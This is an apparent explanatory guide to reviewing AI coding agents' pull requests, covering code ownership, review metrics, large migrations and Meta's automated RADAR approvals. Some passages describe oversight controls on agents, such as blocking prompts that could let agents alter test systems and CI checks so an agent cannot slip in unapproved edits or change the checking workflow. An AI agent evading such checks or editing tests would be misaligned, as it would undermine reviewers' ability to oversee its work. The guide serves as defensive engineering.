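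Leaving files unowned makes gaps in the CODEOWNERS file riskier, because the classifier may be the only reviewer of code in a new folder such as `sso/`. The shop should therefore let the classifier approve changes only in folders that somebody has deliberately left unowned, and have a person review changes to files that match no line in CODEOWNERS.

A classifier like Vercel's could also miss the edit to `is_past()` that kept old sessions alive, because nothing in that diff mentions logins. If it labeled the edit low risk, no colleague would review it either.

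Owners will get less relief than one would expect from the headline figures. Of the shop's 100 weekly pull requests, 26 go to an expert because of their path, and a classifier can spare people only some of the other 74. An identity engineer who also reviews page templates for colleagues will have more time for login code, but one who reviews only login code won't save any time. To reduce that engineer's reviews, the shop has to narrow the owned paths, for instance by leaving the translated login messages without an owner.

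Whether a low-risk change can skip review also depends on who asked for it. InfoQ's *Rigorous Yet Sustainable Human Reviews in the AI Era* (2026) reports a talk in which Artie Shevchenko supported skipping peer review for low-risk changes if teams are small and most developers are code owners. The likely reason is that such developers know the code they are changing. With a coding agent, a web developer can change a folder they have never opened, so a team may meet both conditions and still have developers changing code they don't know.

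### Measuring your own reviews

A team can answer most of these questions from its own history. This command lists the reviews on merged pull requests that changed `auth/`:

```
gh pr list --repo shop/store --base main --state merged --limit 100 \
  --json number,createdAt,files,reviews --jq '
    .[] | select(any(.files[]; .path | startswith("auth/")))
        | .number as $n | .createdAt as $opened
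        | .reviews[]
        | [$n, $opened, .submittedAt, .author.login, .state] | @tsv'
```

Each line shows the time the pull request was opened, the time of the review, the reviewer and their decision. The difference between the two times is the wait, including any time the pull request spent as a draft. Only reviews by members of the identity team count. A pull request with no reviews produces no line, so the team needs a separate check for merges that nobody reviewed.

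The best measure of time to owner review is the median, alongside the times for the slowest tenth of reviews, because the median can be three hours even if one change in ten waits a week.

The share of approvals without a comment is useful only alongside the size of the changes. Large changes that an owner approved within a few minutes and without a comment are the ones to look at. The share shouldn't become a target, because reviewers can lower it by writing "looks good".

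The most informative measure is how many defects owners find on each protected path. A defect counts as found in review if an owner's comment led the author to correct the code's behaviour, so remarks about naming and layout are left out. Teams can then count the defects that showed up after the merge through reverts, urgent fixes or incidents. Rewind's system does part of this automatically by looking up whether the AI approved a pull request mentioned in an incident report.

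Here is what twelve weeks might look like at the shop. The defects, waits and comment rates are invented.

| Path | Pull requests | Median wait for an owner | Approved without comment | Defects found in review | Defects found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `auth/` | 60 | 5 hours | 45% | 9 | 1 |
| `payments/` | 48 | 20 minutes | 90% | 1 | 5 |
| manifest and lockfiles | 144 | 3 hours | 95% | 0 | 0 |
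| `tests/acceptance/` | 48 | 2 days | 60% | 4 | 0 |

Owners approve almost everything without comment in both `payments/` and the dependency files, but the two cases need different responses. The payments team approved changes containing five of the six known defects, so its reviews are too quick and the path still needs protection. Asking agents for smaller pull requests, or having the two reviewers check different things, might help. Nobody found a defect in the dependency files before or after the merge, so a vulnerability scanner could probably replace the owner there. The owners of the acceptance tests find real problems but take two days, so that team needs more members.

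With numbers this small, one bad week can skew the results. Each month, the team can pick ten silent approvals and ask a different owner to review the same changes. The second owner may find defects that the first one missed and that reverts might not have revealed for months. The same check works for changes that a classifier approved.

Separating agent pull requests from human ones, which requires agents to have their own accounts, would fill the gap in the 2024 data. If the identity team comments on half of its colleagues' changes but only a tenth of the agent's, either the agent's work is better or the team reads it less carefully. A second review of a few of the agent's changes would show which.

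A team could also choose at random which low-risk changes skip review, a test Vercel didn't run. But few companies have enough changes to tell whether skipping review leads to more reverts. Detecting a rise in the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8% would take about 5,800 changes in each group, by the usual statistical standards. The shop would need three years to collect that many, even if the classifier rated all 74 of its other weekly pull requests low risk. A second review of ten changes a month won't give a precise rate either, but it can reveal a serious problem much sooner.

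## Handling one agent change that needs many owners

Path rules work well when a pull request affects one or two teams. A broad change that makes much the same edit in many owners' files needs approval from each owner. An agent can produce such a change in an afternoon, but getting the approvals can take weeks.

Suppose a company with 40 teams keeps its code in one repository and wants to stop using an old logging function, `log_event()`. A developer asks an agent to replace it with the newer `logger.info()`. The agent edits 10,000 calls in 4,000 files, and every team owns some of those files. The company requires owner approval, so the pull request needs 40 approvals.

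### Why forty approvals take so long

Even if each of the 40 teams has a 90% chance of answering within a day, and the teams answer independently, the probability that all of them do so is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. On average, four teams will be late, and a single late team can hold up the merge.

The length of the wait depends on how the answers are spread out. Suppose a team takes one day on average and the times follow an exponential distribution, so that a team that hasn't answered yet is always equally likely to answer in the next hour. With 40 teams still to answer, the first approval arrives after a fortieth of a day on average, the next one after another thirty-ninth, and so on. The last remaining team takes a full day:

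1/40 + 1/39 + … + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 4.3 days

Ten teams would need 2.9 days by the same calculation. Real waits probably have a longer tail. If one team in ten takes at least a week, the chance that at least one of the 40 does is 98.5%, so nearly every broad change would take that long. The teams aren't fully independent, though. A company-wide reminder speeds up all of them at once, and shared causes like that raise the chance that all 40 answer within a week above 1.5%.

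Meanwhile, colleagues keep editing the same files. Suppose their edits conflict with the agent's change every two and a half days on average. The agent can resolve each conflict in minutes, but this alters the diff, and if the branch is set to dismiss stale approvals, GitHub cancels all of them. All 40 owners then have to approve again before the next conflict. With exponential waiting times, they succeed in about one round in five, so the change takes five rounds and about ten days on average. An owner asked to approve the same edit a fifth time is unlikely to read it closely.

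Corrections have the same effect as conflicts. If each of the 40 teams has a 2% chance of asking for a correction, there is a 55% chance that at least one team will. The company could stop dismissing stale approvals, but reducing the number of approvals each pull request needs is safer.

### Review by the person who launched the agent

The easiest improvement is for the developer to read the change before any owner does. Tian Pan, who blogs at tianpan.co, recommends treating an agent's review request as unsent until the person who launched the agent has approved it, and requiring that approval before the merge. On GitHub, the agent can open the pull request as a draft, and the developer can mark it ready after reading it.

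In this review, the developer should remove unrelated edits. GitHub suggests asking for a smaller pull request if you can't describe its purpose in one sentence. "Replace `log_event()` with `logger.info()`" passes that test, and the developer can take out anything the sentence doesn't cover, such as a function that the agent also tidied.

Google's experience suggests that some of an agent's edits will need to be removed before code owners see them. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that made room for larger ID numbers in the company's advertising code. An expert engineer started the tool, then checked and corrected its edits before sending them to the owners. In most cases the engineer had to revert at least some of the edits because they were wrong or unnecessary. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*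 (2025) describes a system that ran every night and gave developers only the changes that passed all its automatic checks. The developers still examined those changes before sending them to code owners.

The developer who launched the agent knows the task but doesn't know all 40 teams' code. Suppose `log_event()` removes card numbers before it writes to the log and `logger.info()` doesn't. A web developer whose code never handles cards could easily miss the difference, but a payments engineer would probably notice it. The change also still needs 40 approvals after the developer reviews it.

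### Dividing the change among its owners

The agent can instead open 40 pull requests, one for each team's files. If the teams answer in one day on average, about 25 of the 40 can merge within a day, though the last still takes 4.3 days. Each pull request is a fortieth of the size of the full change, so it has a merge conflict only about once in a hundred days. A correction for one team also no longer cancels the other teams' approvals.

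Google has worked this way for many years. Wright's *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter in the company's 2020 book on software engineering, describes a tool called Rosie that divides a big change along project and ownership boundaries. Rosie tests each part, sends it to a suitable owner and adds reviewers if that owner doesn't respond. It also limits how many parts of one change can be open at a time. Google was still using Rosie in 2025. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (2025) reports 31,984 commits that the tool generated in moving the company's software to a different type of processor.

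Splitting the change shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. If 40 owners spend twenty minutes each, they spend more than thirteen hours in total on one logging function. Nikolov and colleagues moved 5,359 test files to a newer testing library in three months by splitting the changes among owners. Review was the bottleneck, and they limited how many changes they generated each week.

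Each owner also sees only a small part of the change, so a mistake repeated in every part can pass 40 quick reviews. Wright reports that local owners often only skimmed these changes because they trusted the engineers who made them.

Some parts may never merge at all. Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg*, followed 2,333 pull requests that an AI-assisted system generated for the company's teams. A central team checked them in batches before handing them over. These were the results at least two months after each pull request opened:

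| | C++ build files | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

The system compiled the C++ projects and ran their tests before opening a pull request. The Python changes passed only basic checks, so an owner would find out whether they worked by deploying them. Corchero and colleagues think this explains much of the difference. They also note that the C++ work started earlier and had a part-time engineer to support reviews, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of testing.

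These figures understate how useful the changes were. Owners rejected a Python change in 51 repositories. In 34 of these, they later did the migration themselves, and 14 of those teams reused most of the generated work. Owners often complained that they couldn't push corrections to the bot's branch. Giving them that permission would be an easy improvement.

The migrations had no deadline, and each team had to accept work and risk for a benefit spread across the company. A security fix would probably have received more responses. Bloomberg's teams also work in many separate repositories, and the researchers don't expect the problem to take the same form in a company with a single repository.

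### Whether splitting makes things worse

Pan calls splitting the change "strictly worse" than approving the pattern once. He argues that splitting requires more coordination, guarantees a half-finished migration and leaves old and new code mixed together, which the migration was supposed to end. Bloomberg's results support his point about half-finished migrations.

But Google's process differs somewhat from the one he criticises. Before an engineer starts a large change, a committee of about a dozen people reads a short proposal. Wright says the committee commonly sends all the reviews to a single "global approver", who can approve changes anywhere in the repository. Rosie still splits the change so that each part can be tested and merged separately, but the global approver can decide on all the parts. Local owners get a request only when the review needs their knowledge of the code.

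The remaining disagreement is about whether the code should merge all at once. With one approver who answers in a day on average, the logging change has about a 71% chance of merging before its first conflict, so a single merge is realistic, though not in a repository as busy as Google's. Wright explains that Google gave up sweeping single commits because conflicts and test failures became too hard to handle. A single merge is also awkward to undo. If the new function breaks the payment page, reverting the merge restores all 10,000 old calls, whereas merging in parts lets the company revert only the payments part.

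Mixing old and new code does little harm if both versions work. Nikolov and colleagues replaced an old date and time library only in code whose reviewers had time to review the change, and added conversion functions where migrated code met unmigrated code. The two logging functions can coexist without conversion. A CI check that rejects new calls to `log_event()` would keep the number of unmigrated calls from growing. If the old and new versions can't coexist, the company needs to merge all the changes at once or use a temporary version that supports both.

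Pan is right that forty separate decisions about a mechanical edit are mostly wasted effort, but "strictly worse" is too strong. The logging company could have one expert approve the pattern, then merge the edits in several parts if it wants the option to revert them separately.

### Approving the transformation once

Pan argues for a single approval because a mechanical change is one decision applied ten thousand times. He estimates that one team can review the rule in an hour, while a hundred teams would take a week and add no safety, because a reviewer who reads fifteen renamed calls knows nothing the first reviewer didn't. He gives no measurements. The card numbers are a counterexample, because the payments engineer knows something the logging expert may not.

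The argument also depends on how the agent made the edits. If it wrote and ran a script, the same rule applied everywhere, and an expert can read that rule. If it opened 4,000 files and edited them one by one, the model generated each edit separately, and the edits may differ in ways nobody asked for. The edits that Google's engineers had to revert came from a model working on the files directly.

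The developer should therefore ask the agent for a script wherever the task allows it. The script goes into `main` first, in a small pull request that the logging experts review. The agent then runs it and opens the broad change. CI can confirm that the broad change contains nothing else:

```bash
set -eu
start=$(git merge-base "$BASE_SHA" "$HEAD_SHA")
git switch --detach "$start"
python tools/replace_log_calls.py
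git add --all
git diff --cached --exit-code "$HEAD_SHA"
```

This check starts from the commit where the agent's branch left `main`, runs the approved script and compares the result with the pull request. It fails if the pull request contains any extra edit. The check uses the version of the script from `main`, even if the agent changed the script on its own branch. The agent must not be able to change the workflow that runs the check. If the company merges the change in parts, the script needs an option to process one folder at a time. After a conflict, the agent can rerun the script on the latest code instead of repairing the old diff by hand.

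Google's global approvers use tools that automatically approve every edit with the expected form, so they read only the unusual ones. If 9,700 of the logging edits match the form and 300 don't, the expert should read all 300, because an edit to a call that spans several lines or uses the function's return value is more likely to go wrong than an edit to a plain call.

Chromium's version of this process, described in *Chrome Large Scale Changes*, applies to work that splits into 30 or more changes. The author first has to convince a domain reviewer, someone with the expertise and authority to approve the technical direction. The author can then bypass the owners for the duration of the work, but a second person still has to spot-check the changes and approve them. If the change is too risky or controversial for this, the owners of each directory approve their own part. The owners of certain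 core libraries can also approve smaller changes in other teams' directories, but only mechanical updates that follow from a change to their own library.

### Checking a random sample

Pan suggests checking a random sample of the edited sites to confirm that the agent applied the pattern correctly. At thirty seconds per site, checking 300 of the 10,000 logging calls takes two and a half hours, compared with 83 hours for checking all of them.

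If the reviewer finds no errors in the 300, that is good evidence that errors are uncommon, but not that there are none:

| Wrong sites among 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 contains none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 5% |

If a reviewer checks 300 of 10,000 sites and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 100 wrong sites, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to ten wrong sites would require a clean sample of about 2,600. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer notices only half of them, up to about 200 sites could be wrong after a clean sample of 300.

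A hundred mistakes may not matter if they are log messages with the wrong wording, but they would be a serious breach if they were calls that write card numbers to a log. Errors of that kind tend to be concentrated in one team's code. If payments owns 40 of the 10,000 calls, the sample has a 30% chance of including none of them. The company can check a fixed number of calls from each team, such as ten, and every call in the folders where an error would do serious harm.

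If the sample contains an error, the agent should find the cause, fix the script and rerun it, rather than correct only that one site. The reviewer then needs a new random sample, because rechecking the old one only shows that the known error is gone.

### Giving owners time to object

An objection period lets a change merge unless an owner objects before a deadline. Pan proposes it for mechanical changes, instead of waiting for each team's approval. A period of five working days is no faster than the 4.3-day average above, but it is a fixed limit, so a team that never answers can't hold up the other 39.

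But silence doesn't show that anybody read the change. If Bloomberg had used a two-month objection period, 1,375 undecided pull requests would have merged. That might have been acceptable for the C++ build files, which had already compiled and passed their tests. For the Python packages, it would have merged untested changes that the code's owners had never looked at. Treating silence as consent is reasonable only when automatic tests would catch most of the damage and a revert would repair the rest.

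The notice should state the deadline, link to the approved script and list the team's own files, since few people will search through 4,000. Teams also need to know what happens if they object. Wright explains that owners at Google can question a change and appeal to the committee, but they can't veto the whole migration. The logging company could leave out an objecting team's folder and continue with the rest while the experts discuss the problem.

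GitHub's path rules have no timer, so the company has to build one. A scheduled job can set a required check to "passed" after five working days. An owner objects by submitting a review that requests changes. If the company has split the change by team, the objection stops only the part that belongs to that owner's team.

### How Meta approves changes without a human reviewer

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published example of these shortcuts, RADAR, a system that reviews changes and merges the ones it classifies as safe. Over a year, the amount of code in each change that people merged grew by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. Agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

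RADAR applies different checks depending on where a change comes from:

| Source | What has to pass | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| fixed script | one review of the script | no daily cap |
| script that uses an AI model | fixed rules, a risk score and an AI review of each change | no daily cap |
| agent following a saved prompt | the same checks, plus the prompt's record over 60 days | 10 to 2,000 changes a day |
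| person | checks on the author and files, a risk score and an AI review | by default, only the safest 5% by risk score |

Meta approves a fixed script once for all the changes the script makes, but examines each change that a model writes. The logging company should do the same. Meta's AI reviewer accepts a change only if it can put every edit into a safe category, such as removing unused code, and its confidence is at least eight out of ten.

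Changes from an agent's saved prompt can merge without a person only if, over 60 days, the prompt has caused no production incidents, had few reverts and rejections, and produced a minimum number of merged changes. The paper doesn't give this minimum, but it matters because a prompt with only 50 merged changes and no incidents could still cause an incident in about 6% of its changes, by the same calculation as for the sample of logging calls. The daily cap limits the damage if a prompt with a good record starts to fail.

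RADAR excludes open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on company accounts) and anything that needs an additional review, leaving these to people. Meta also blocks prompts that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. It blocks prompts with words such as "test" in their names too, so that agents don't alter the test system unsupervised. After RADAR approves an agent's change, a person can still reject it during a delay before the merge.

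RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the paper. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Their median time in review was 35% lower than for human-reviewed changes. The paper also reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which can't be right as written because a time can't fall by more than 100%. It may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long to close.

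### Why the low failure rates prove less than they seem to

RADAR picks safe changes and sends the others to people, so the changes it keeps should fail less often even if its reviews catch nothing. In the paper's example, Meta's risk score can flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes then contain only 40% of the harmful ones. Sorting alone therefore makes a flagged change more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one.

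RADAR sorts more strictly than that, since it also excludes certain files and rejects any change the AI reviewer flags as risky. Sorting could explain most of the difference in incidents. The same problem affected Vercel's comparison, where engineers chose which low-risk changes to review. To find out whether human review would have prevented anything, Meta would have to have people review a random selection of eligible changes and compare the results. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random.

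A smaller problem is that the paper calculates the rates over all reviewed changes, including about 204,000 that RADAR didn't merge. Some of those may never have merged, in which case they couldn't have failed. Even if none of them merged, the incident rate would rise only from a fiftieth to about a thirtieth of the comparison rate, which doesn't change the overall conclusion.

The company also relaxed one risk limit, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and reports no loss of safety. But readers can't check this, because the paper gives a single incident rate for the whole rollout instead of separate rates for before and after.

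*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) raises a broader objection to automatic review, asking what independent evidence is left if one model writes a change and another approves it. Meta still has tests and fixed rules. For a fixed script, approval doesn't depend on a model at all, which is another reason to prefer a script for a broad change. For high-risk changes, the paper recommends independent analysis tools, tests, review by the owner and a gradual release to users.

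The Meta results do support the idea that a company can find a large group of changes that seldom fail and stop making people wait for them. The logging change would probably belong to that group in most of the 4,000 files. The results provide much less evidence about login or payment code.

### Keeping protected paths out of the shortcuts

Changes to protected paths should need the same approvals however mechanical the edit looks. These paths include login and permission code, payments, database migrations, infrastructure, workflows, acceptance tests, agent instruction files and the CODEOWNERS file. Pan makes the same exception for login, billing and migrations, where he says silence must never count as consent.

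Chromium's process for large changes is a useful model, but it seems to let them bypass owners even in folders that accept approval only from special reviewers, since the published rules mention no exception. These reviewers cover project governance, third-party code, security and privacy. A team that copies the process should add an exception for these folders. Chromium's automatic approver for simple changes never counts as an owner. Chromium explains that otherwise anyone could use it to undo a security fix without another person seeing the change.

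On GitHub, the logging company can let an expert approve for most owners by dividing its review rules among three rulesets:

| Ruleset for `main` | What it requires | Who can bypass it, for pull requests only |
|---|---|---|
| Basic review | a pull request and one approval | the on-call lead |
| Owner approval | approval from code owners | the on-call lead and a small broad-change team |
| Protected paths | approvals from named teams, through the required reviewer rule | nobody |

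A member of the broad-change team can merge the logging change without the 40 owner approvals, but still needs one approval from someone else, which should come from the logging expert. If the change touches `auth/`, it also needs the security team's approvals, because nobody can bypass the third ruleset. If owner approval and basic review were in the same ruleset, a member could merge a broad change that nobody else had read.

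Members of the broad-change team should run their agents under separate accounts that can't use the bypass. The company can follow Chromium's practice of granting the permission for one migration at a time. An administrator adds the developer to the team when the experts approve the script, and removes the developer after the last merge.

While the bypass lasts, the developer can merge any change outside the protected paths with one approval, not just mechanical edits. The company can check the ruleset's log for bypasses on pull requests unrelated to the migration.

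The script should skip the protected paths, and the agent should open a separate pull request for each protected path. Otherwise 12 logging calls in `auth/` would hold up the other 9,988 until two security engineers approved them. If a push ruleset restricts workflow files, the script has to skip those too, or GitHub will reject the whole push.

The separate pull request for `payments/` might contain only 40 calls, few enough for a payments engineer to read each one and ask what happens to the card numbers.
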